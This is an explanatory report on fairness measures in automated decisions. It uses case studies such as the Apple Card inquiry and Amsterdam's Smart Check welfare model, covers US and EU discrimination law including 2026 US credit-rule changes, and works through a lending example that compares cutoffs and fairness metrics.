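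The committee did not calculate a flip rate, but its assumptions are enough to estimate one. If scores follow a bell curve, referring the top 20% of each group puts the cutoff 0.84 standard deviations above the majority average for majority applicants and 0.06 below that average for minority applicants. About 32% of majority applicants and 16% of minority applicants score between the two cutoffs. Minority applicants made up 30% of the total, so about 27% of all applicants would have had a different result in the other group, compared with none if the committee had used raw scores.

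The committee worried that employers would assume that people with the same reported score had the same raw score or expected performance. Critics objected to the method more fundamentally, and William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered it illegal racial discrimination.

Congress ended the dispute with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Section 106 forbids employers and referral agencies to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for tests that predict poorly, so the committee's statistical argument gives an employer no defence.

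### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women and described the inquiry in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

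The department used regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to compare men's and women's outcomes while allowing for differences in their finances. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

This comparison concerns similar people, but it is still a group measure because a regression usually estimates an average difference between men and women. If the bank had treated some women better than similar men and others worse, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average.

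The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. Spouses who shared finances typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage or had several credit cards. The couples considered spouses with shared assets alike, while the bank compared each person's credit history. In the terms of Dwork and her co-authors, they disagreed about the similarity metric. The department accepted the bank's metric because the law allows lenders to consider such differences in credit history.

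The published report gives neither approval rates nor average credit limits for men and women, so readers can't calculate a statistical parity gap. The gap could be large even if the department's finding is correct. For example, if 80% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants had long credit histories, and a bank approved 90% of people with long histories and 40% of people with short ones, it would approve 80% of men and 65% of women. A regression that controlled for credit history would find no difference between men and women.

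A flip test would probably have added little, because the department found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its lending model.

The absence of a gap is meaningful only if credit histories are a fair basis for comparison. The department acknowledged that they can reflect past discrimination and gave the example of payday loans, which are short-term and high-cost. Payday lenders do not typically report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit records. Defaulting can therefore damage a borrower's record, while repaying usually doesn't improve it. Comparing people with the same record does not correct for this imbalance.

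Applicants could not easily have made their own comparisons. The department noted that federal law required lenders to explain refusals, but not the credit limits they offered to people they accepted.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a wrongful investigation can harm someone even if they later receive the benefit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses data from the city to analyse the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials built it and why they gave it up.

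The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

A "positive" decision here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant. The table shows four measures that Lighthouse calculated for the original model.

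| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged people among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. Measured by the false discovery rate, the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

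The false positive share depends on how many people in a group need no investigation. Based on the table, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. Equalising the false positive rate would have protected these applicants better. Both measures rely on caseworkers' judgements about who needed investigating, which the city admitted were subjective.

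In the first tests, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Human caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, much as the reweighing algorithm does. Among past cases that merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that did not. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

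When groups differ in how many people merit investigation, the theorems rule out equality on all these measures at once, but they still allow several gaps to shrink together. Lighthouse therefore overstates the result when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. In the table, wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow every gap except the one in false discovery rates.

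The city then tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. These results contradicted *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, which reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation.

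The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain some of the extra flags. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse points out that a higher cutoff could have solved this problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because the pilot was small. The pilot also showed that reweighting can equalise a measure on one set of applicants but not on the next.

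Neither the city nor the journalists reported an individual fairness measure. A flip test on nationality would have given zero before and after reweighting, because nationality was not an input to the model. Consistency would have been more informative, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The journalists obtained several versions of the model and used them to score a hypothetical applicant. With the same access, an auditor could compare pairs of similar, invented applicants, but could not estimate how many real applicants the model treated inconsistently.

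Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting bias against migrants as a whole might leave bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project altogether.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

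### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main categories. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

Disparate treatment is close to what the flip rate measures, but courts also consider why the decision-maker acted. A lender that chose postcodes as a feature in order to exclude Black applicants would commit disparate treatment even if its classifier had a flip rate of zero.

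A disparate impact claim starts with a group measure, usually a difference in selection rates. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, it has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
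3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less impact that would serve its needs.

A statistical parity gap is therefore evidence of discrimination but does not prove it.

A decision-maker who tries to remove a disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

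Group-specific thresholds are the clearest example of the problem because they hold applicants to different standards based on their group. Section 106 expressly bans them for employment tests. According to the New York department's report, federal and state law bar lenders from considering sex or marital status. If the groups in the lending example were men and women, the lower cutoff for group B would therefore be very hard to defend in the United States, even though it brings the statistical parity gap to zero.

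Using the protected attribute only in training is easier to defend, but its legality is less settled. With reweighing or exponentiated gradient, the finished model can apply one rule to everyone without using group membership as an input. In *Ricci*, the court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity, and training a model is arguably a form of test design.

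The opposing argument is that the developer still chose the model because of its effect on racial groups. Wilms and Heitz also showed that a model can learn what amount to separate cutoffs for each group from features that reveal group membership. A court might regard such a model as disparate treatment by indirect means. A model that narrows the gap because it no longer uses a misleading feature would be easier to defend than one that detects race and compensates for it.

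### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

The third stage of a disparate impact claim gives developers a reason to look for other models that work about as well and have a smaller gap. Because of predictive multiplicity, such a model may well exist. A search could work like this:

1. Train many models with different features, settings and definitions of the outcome.
2. Measure each model's performance and group gap, using the protected attribute only for this measurement.
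3. Choose a model with a smaller gap and acceptable performance.
4. Measure the chosen model again on new data.

The last step is necessary because the smallest gap among hundreds of models is probably partly due to chance. Title VII doesn't specify how much performance an employer must give up, so the parties can disagree about how large a loss is acceptable.

If no candidate model takes the protected attribute as an input, the flip rate cannot help a lender choose between them. The lender could instead use consistency or a Lipschitz check to choose between models with similar performance and gaps.

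After five Black candidates failed Illinois's licensing exam for insurance agents in 1976, the Golden Rule insurance company sued on their behalf. The settlement became known as the Golden Rule procedure. According to the National Academies, it required the exam's designers to prefer questions that at least 40% of candidates answered correctly and on which the rates of correct answers among Black and white candidates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The procedure changed the exam for everyone and did not adjust individual scores. It reduced the difference in results only modestly, partly because some topics had too few questions to choose from.

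Changing what a model predicts can have a much larger effect. Carey and Wu describe a US tool that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less was spent on them. Of the patients the tool selected for extra care, 17.7% were Black, and researchers estimated that correcting the bias would raise the share to 46.5%. Predicting illness directly should also give equally ill patients more similar treatment, so a better target can improve both group and individual fairness.

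Using new data can be another alternative. Goldman Sachs offered a "second look" to some Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. Applicants could let the bank consider their past purchases of Apple devices, and those it approved got a limit of up to $2,500. Nobody lost an approval, because the bank used the extra data only after a refusal. The bank ended the programme when it found that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

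### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It is hard to show that a rule is necessary if a less harmful one would work as well, so developers also have a reason to look for alternatives under EU law.

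A decision-maker generally cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that it makes predictions more accurate. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics.

Group-specific thresholds would usually be direct discrimination under EU law unless they qualified as positive action, which is allowed within limits to compensate for disadvantage. The EU Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men when the employer also considers each candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex. If the scores are accurate, a lower cutoff for one group has much the same effect as the Swedish rule. If the scores understate that group's ability,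 its members may not be less qualified, but the decision-maker would have to prove this.

Using the protected attribute when training a model but not when running it avoids openly applying different rules to different groups. As in the United States, some legal risk remains because the model may still rely on features that reveal the attribute.

EU directives forbid age discrimination in employment but not in lending, and the directive on racial equality does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Amsterdam measured and corrected its model's bias by nationality, so a claim under that directive would have had to be based on ethnic origin. National laws can prohibit more than the directives do.

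### US rules in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact as a basis for its own enforcement. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, explains the order in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII.

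Credit rules have changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and a rule called Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. Since 1977, Regulation B had included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) identifies three main changes:

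- The rule effectively ends disparate impact liability under ECOA.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, so that the ban focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate.
- It restricts for-profit lenders' use of protected attributes in special purpose credit programmes, which help groups with poor access to credit.

The restriction on special purpose programmes matters for mitigation because these programmes had given lenders a lawful way to consider race or sex directly. The narrower ban on discouragement also affects people who never apply and so would not appear in any audit of a classifier. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the old ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised.

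The CFPB's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, presents its changes as a clarification of what the statute requires. The agency's main legal argument, as summarised in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), is that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes, and that this phrase does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. The agency also noted that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and earlier regulators had consistently taken the opposite view of ECOA for 50 years.

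Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. One of the plaintiffs, SolasAI, sells software that tests models for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that written arguments will not finish until 12 January 2027. It says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed the other lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

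Lenders still have reasons to measure group gaps. KPMG reports that the CFPB's rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws unchanged. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that act in 2015, so a mortgage lender can face a disparate impact claim that a credit card company would not face under ECOA. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included failing to test its AI models for disparate impact.

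The federal changes do not make group-specific thresholds legally safer, because disparate treatment is still banned. A lender covered only by the new Regulation B has less legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model. It also has more reason to document why it chose such a model, in case someone argues that it chose it for its racial effects.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Developers need to know people's protected attributes to measure or correct a group gap, but EU data protection law restricts the use of some of this information. These "special categories" include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

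Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

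These conditions are easier to meet with reweighting than with post-processing that sets a separate threshold for each ethnic group. A developer can use ethnicity data to reweight the training data and check the retrained model, then delete the ethnicity data. Post-processing with separate thresholds requires the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system operates, which is difficult to reconcile with the duty to delete it.

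In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a broader exception that would also cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The same package proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so developers should check the Act's current text for the conditions and dates that apply. An exception for processing sensitive data does not authorise different cutoffs for different groups, which would still have to comply with the rules on direct discrimination.

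## How practitioners choose measures, and procedures for choosing them

Discrimination law rules out some mitigation methods, but developers still have many fairness measures to choose from. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 measures, more than 20 of them widely used. Interviews with developers suggest that teams often lack a consistent way to choose among measures.

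### How development teams choose

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners across 23 countries about how they define fairness, turn it into requirements and test for it. Participants tended at first to confuse fairness with accuracy and were unclear about the measures. They often found it hard to check whether a model was fair. Teams frequently put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

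Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. In the lending example, the common cutoff of 60 and the lower cutoff of 50 for group B each give the right decision for 16 of the 20 applicants (80%). But the common cutoff has a 20-point gap in approval rates, and the lower cutoff for group B has a flip rate of 20%.

Vague requirements also make choosing a measure harder. Boufaied and colleagues quote one from earlier research that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Taken literally, this would stop a lender from considering income. The vocabulary confuses researchers too. Boufaied and colleagues describe demographic parity and statistical parity as two measures that a system can rarely satisfy together, although both terms refer to the same measure.

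Twenty-six interviews can't establish how common these habits are. An earlier study by Holstein and colleagues, which combined 35 interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners, found that practitioners cared most about collecting better data and auditing with limited demographic information, while researchers concentrated on algorithms. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that neither the Holstein study nor a later one with 18 interviews guided practitioners towards suitable measures.

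Toolkits make measures easy to calculate, but they can make choosing harder. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Fairlearn toolkit lists 16 measures and AIF360 offers 45. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source audit toolkit that data scientists and policymakers used on real projects before its release. Both the data scientists and the policymakers complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on how to relate them to the problem at hand.

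Luo and colleagues say that developers tend to pick popular measures that are easy to implement, or reuse those from an earlier evaluation, and often apply the same ones to every protected attribute. Researchers also tend to use few measures. Majumder and colleagues reviewed 60 recent papers and found only 13 that used more than five.

Some practitioners informally compare individual cases as well as group measures, as in a study of loan applications cited in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023). This can uncover a strange decision, but a handful of cases chosen by hand can't be used to estimate a flip rate.

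### What lay people prefer

Luo and colleagues asked 30 people without AI expertise to make the developer's choices. They showed each person a model that rated the credit of 200 applicants from the German Credit data. In sessions of almost two hours, participants selected the features on which the model should not discriminate, paired each feature with a fairness measure, and set the most unfairness they would accept. They could use any of eight measures or design their own.

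The results cover 26 of the 30 participants. These 26 made 128 choices of measure. The other four cared about whether the model used the right features to judge if someone could afford a loan, rather than about its outcomes.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Flip test | 31 |
| Custom measure | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
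| Other group measures | 3 |
| Statistical parity | 0 |

The study calls its flip test "counterfactual fairness", but the test changes one feature and keeps the rest the same, without a causal model.

Participants chose individual measures 49 times and group measures 51 times, so neither kind was clearly more popular. Nobody chose statistical parity, which developers use very often. Conditional statistical parity also compares approval rates, but among people who are alike in a relevant feature such as loan size, so participants may have objected only to comparing approval rates without regard to people's finances. The software also described each measure's strengths and limitations, which could have discouraged participants from choosing some measures.

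Of the 26 participants, 20 used different measures for different features. Participants chose the flip test most often for age and for whether the applicant had a telephone, usually because they thought these features irrelevant to a loan. For foreign workers, the most common choice was equalised odds.

Seven people designed a custom measure for gender. Custom measures mostly combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity with a flip test. In the lending example, the shared cutoff of 60 satisfies both equal opportunity and the flip test, so it would pass this combined measure despite its 20-point gap in approval rates.

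On average, the participants accepted 6% unfairness for the flip test on age and 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign workers, which is stricter than the difference of about 10% that developers commonly accept. These figures are less reliable than the participants' choices of measure, because the researchers asked the abstract question of what number between 0% and 100% was acceptable, and nine participants said that the measures took considerable effort to understand. Limits for custom measures ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

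Most participants were in their twenties and had a degree, and the model made no decision about them. People who have been refused a loan might choose differently. The study is good evidence that a developer's usual measure may not match what applicants consider fair, but it is too small to estimate public opinion.

Getting people to agree on a measure is also difficult. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 lay people first chose measures for a credit-rating model and then negotiated in three groups of six. No measure was the overall favourite, and groups typically compromised by combining several. Some combinations are unworkable. If a group asked the lender for both a parity gap and a flip rate of zero, a single cutoff could satisfy both only by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

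*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) proposes inferring a measure from people's preferences instead of asking them abstract questions about measures. People repeatedly choose between two sets of results, and an algorithm finds the measure that best fits their choices. The preliminary user study was about cancer diagnosis, so it did not test whether people can express views about fairness this way.

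### How far the measures agree

Majumder and colleagues investigated whether developers need so many measures. They used seven datasets and three versions of logistic regression: one without mitigation, one with reweighing and one with an in-processing method. After repeating each experiment on 25 splits of the data, they calculated 26 measures of the models' predictions and grouped those that tended to rise and fall together. The distance between two measures was

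distance = 1 − |rank correlation|

The 26 measures formed seven clusters. One contained the statistical parity gap, the disparate impact ratio and the differences in true and false positive rates. Another contained measures based on the false discovery rate, which is the share of favourable predictions that are wrong. A third contained the generalised entropy index and two related measures of inequality; the between-group versions of these measures fell in a different cluster. The paper advises developers to decide what type of fairness they want and then test one measure from each relevant cluster.

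This is useful for shortening a report but risky for choosing a mitigation method, because measures that usually move together can still conflict over a particular change. For example, lowering group B's cutoff to 50 closes the gap in approval rates but opens a 20-point gap in true positive rates, even though both measures belong to the same cluster. Conversely, the signed and absolute versions of the average odds difference fell into different clusters, although they use the same two error rates.

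Whether a model counts as fair also depends heavily on the tolerance. The study used AIF360's limits, which count a difference as fair if it is between −0.1 and 0.1. One of its inequality measures, the coefficient of variation, is twice the square root of the generalised entropy index, so the two always rank models in the same order. Yet on a heart disease dataset, the index counted as fair at 0.091 and the coefficient as unfair at 0.602. A developer should therefore set a separate tolerance for each measure.

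Majumder and colleagues conclude that an analysis can leave out the inequality measures because their values hardly changed between experiments. This is a weak reason to ignore individual fairness. Some of these measures have very small values, so even a large relative change looks minor. The inequality measures also compare the classifier's errors across people rather than its treatment of similar people.

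The 26 measures did not include the flip rate. The study calculated consistency only for the datasets themselves. Consistency and the difference in outcome rates between groups led to opposite verdicts on six of the seven datasets. With these limits, a developer could not have substituted either measure for the other.

### Published selection procedures

Saleiro and colleagues responded to the complaints about their toolkit by designing a "fairness tree" with policymakers. A developer using the tree answers whether the organisation will act on the model's predictions, and whether its actions will help or hurt people. The developer should then compare false positives between groups if the actions could hurt people, as with inspections that lead to fines, or false negatives if the actions help.

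In one of the paper's examples, a US city planned to offer support to the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system, out of about 400,000. Since the support would help the people selected, the tree led to the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who did return. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

In this case the measure provides very little information about the model. About 4.4% of the population returned, or roughly 17,600 people, and the model's 150 selections included only about 110 of them. The false omission rates would have been almost the same if the city had selected nobody. A developer who follows a selection procedure should therefore check that the recommended measure can change noticeably when the model changes.

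Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, propose the Fairness Compass, a decision tree with nine questions:

1. Does a law or policy aim to improve the position of a disadvantaged group?
2. If so, should the groups receive equal numbers of favourable decisions or have equal rates?
3. Do the groups have equal base rates, or should the developer treat them as equal?
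4. Is the true outcome available?
5. Do any features legitimately explain a difference between groups?
6. Could human bias have affected the recorded outcomes?
7. Is it more important that favourable predictions are correct (precision) or that the model finds everyone who deserves one (recall)?
8. Does the model produce a score or a yes-or-no decision?
9. Which type of error matters most?

The decision tree leads to statistical parity or a variant of it if there is a policy to help a disadvantaged group, if base rates are equal across groups, or if the outcomes are unreliable. Otherwise, it leads to a comparison of error rates or to predictive parity.

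Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) use 13 criteria in *Machine learning fairness notions*, many of which match the Compass questions. They add the legal framework, the likely sources of bias, the consequences of errors and whether the cutoff might change later. In their diagram, they also warn against some measures and rule out others.

Of the three procedures, only theirs includes individual measures. They recommend these measures when discrimination may affect people with a particular combination of attributes, such as Black women, because group measures usually cover only a few broad groups. They also recommend them when a decision-maker might hide deliberate discrimination by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. If the features or recorded outcomes are unreliable, they advise against individual measures and recommend statistical parity. For a claim of disparate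 treatment, they recommend causal measures such as counterfactual fairness.

The procedures can lead to different measures for the same decision. For loans, Ruf and Detyniecki suggest equal opportunity, which means approving creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group. Makhlouf and colleagues likewise say that fairness in lending depends more on approving deserving applicants than on avoiding defaults. But they later recommend predictive parity, because a lender cannot calculate true positive rates without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

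In the lending example, this disagreement could change the decisions. The common cutoff of 60 satisfies equal opportunity but not predictive parity, because four of the six people approved in group A would repay, compared with all four approved in group B. Raising group A's cutoff to 75 would satisfy predictive parity, since everyone approved in either group would repay. It would also equalise approval rates and both error rates. A developer who used only group measures would see no problem with the new cutoff, even though the flip rate would be 25%.

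Developers also need to decide whether a measure applies to scores or to final decisions. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example in which three women have hiring scores of 0.58, 0.80 and 0.55, and three men have 0.65, 0.81 and 0.61. The scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but a cutoff of 0.6 selects all three men and only one woman. They use this example to show that individual fairness permits a large group gap. However, the final decisions are not individually fair either, because the cutoff selects the man with 0.61 and rejects the woman with 0.58, although the metric places them only 0.05 apart.

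None of the three papers reports a test of whether people who follow its procedure choose better measures than people who don't. Ruf and Detyniecki describe their application to insurance fraud as a thought experiment. Saleiro and colleagues applied their toolkit to three public projects but did not compare teams that used the tree with teams that didn't. *FairCompass* (2023), which builds a tool around the Compass, warns practitioners not to assume that the tree's answer is always correct. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) describes a similar framework for recommender systems, which its developers were revising after interviews with practitioners. Interviews can make a procedure easier to use, but they don't show that it leads to fairer decisions.

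For now, these procedures help mainly by making a team write down its assumptions so that other people can dispute them.

### A selection for the lending example

A lender that cares about both groups and individuals could combine the questions in this order:

1. What harm is at stake? The main harm is refusing people who would repay. Approving people who would default can also harm them, so the lender should not simply approve as many people as possible.
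2. Can the lender trust its outcomes and scores? Of the four applicants who scored 65 or 70, the two in group B would repay and the two in group A would default. This suggests that the scores understate group B's ability to repay. Four people are far too few to settle the matter, but a real lender could make the same comparison among thousands of approved borrowers.
3. May the lender use the protected attribute when it makes a decision? If the law forbids this, the lender cannot use separate cutoffs.
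4. Who defines similarity? The lender could propose that people with equal scores are alike, then publish this definition and invite a regulator and applicants to challenge it.
5. Which group measure and which individual measure will the lender use, and how large a departure from each will it tolerate? It should decide before seeing the results, or it may choose the limits that its preferred model happens to meet.
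6. Which method meets those limits?

The answer to the second question affects the fourth. If the scores understate group B by ten points, people with equal recorded scores are not alike, and a correction would count as unfair treatment under the ordinary flip rate. The lender should instead add ten points to group B's scores and check whether people with equal adjusted scores get the same decision.

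Tolerances also depend on the number of applicants. With ten people per group, a five-point limit on the gap would in effect require exact parity. With 1,000 people per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is still about 2.2 points.

The table compares four rules that the lender could adopt.

| Rule | Approved, A and B | Parity gap | Disparate impact ratio | Flip rate | Approved applicants who would default |
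|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff of 60 | 6 and 4 | 20 points | 0.67 | 0% | 2 |
| Cutoff of 60 for A and 55 for B | 6 and 5 | 10 points | 0.83 | 10% | 3 |
| Cutoff of 60 for A and 50 for B | 6 and 6 | 0 points | 1.00 | 20% | 3 |
| Common cutoff of 40 | 9 and 8 | 10 points | 0.89 | 0% | 7 |

Different answers to the first five questions lead to different rules.

| The lender's answers | Rule |
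|---|---|
| The scores are accurate, the group measure is equal opportunity, no flips are acceptable and defaults must be few | Common cutoff of 60 |
| The scores understate group B by about five points, and separate cutoffs are lawful | Cutoff of 60 for A and 55 for B |
| The scores understate group B by about ten points, or a lawful policy requires parity | Cutoff of 60 for A and 50 for B |
| The lender may not use the attribute, the gap must be 10 points or less, and the lender can afford many more loans and defaults | Common cutoff of 40 |

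A 6% limit on the flip rate, like the average limit Luo's participants set for age, would rule out both rules with separate cutoffs. The four-fifths test would rule out only the common cutoff of 60. Applying both limits would leave the lender with the common cutoff of 40, which approves 17 of the 20 applicants. A common cutoff of 45 would have the same gap with 15 approvals and two fewer defaults, so the lender should search for other rules before accepting the best of these four.

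The lender chooses a method only at this point. Separate cutoffs are a form of post-processing, whereas a common cutoff leaves the model as it is. Sometimes none of the available rules is acceptable. Suppose the lender is not allowed to use the attribute, wants a gap of at most 10 points and can make 10 to 12 loans. Every common cutoff that approves this many people leaves a 20-point gap. Reweighing would not help because it has no effect on this lender's records. The lender would first need better information about applicants, such as features that predict repayment well in both groups.

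### Checking the choice on new data

The cutoffs of 75 for group A and 60 for group B looked ideal on every group measure partly because the lender chose and tested them on the same 20 people. The result depends on two members of group A, who scored 65 and 70 and would default. If both would repay instead, these cutoffs would approve only 57% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 80% in group B.

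To avoid this mistake, the lender can train the model on one part of its data, choose the method and cutoffs on another, and use a third part only for the final test. Saleiro and colleagues split their data by time, training each model on records from before a certain date and testing it on later ones. They then moved the date forward six months and repeated the process. Splitting by time suits lending because economic conditions can change between training and use.

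Results from a single split can still be misleading. In Majumder and colleagues' experiments on German Credit, the unmitigated model's median gap between men and women was 16 points. The middle half of the 25 results spanned 12 points, compared with 5 points on the larger COMPAS dataset. With so much variation, one lucky split could make an ineffective method look successful. The lender should retrain the model on each of several splits and report the range of results, since some methods also change the decisions for different people from run to run.

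The same experiments show why the report should include the overall approval rate. Reweighing reduced the median gap on German Credit to zero, but the reweighted model approved 97.5% of applicants, up from 94.5%. Like the common cutoff of 40, it refused few people in either group.

Finally, the lender should list the people whose decisions changed. The next table compares each alternative with the common cutoff of 60.

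| Change | People who gain a loan | Those of them who would repay | People who lose a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower B's cutoff to 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower B's cutoff to 50 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower both cutoffs to 40 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Raise A's cutoff to 75 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering group B's cutoff to 55 halves the parity gap and raises the disparate impact ratio above 0.8. But the only additional loan goes to a person who would default, and who may be worse off as a result. Lowering the cutoff to 50 also gives a loan to someone who would repay. A real lender would not know these outcomes in advance, but it could learn how often applicants just below the cutoff repay by approving a small random sample of them and tracking their repayments.
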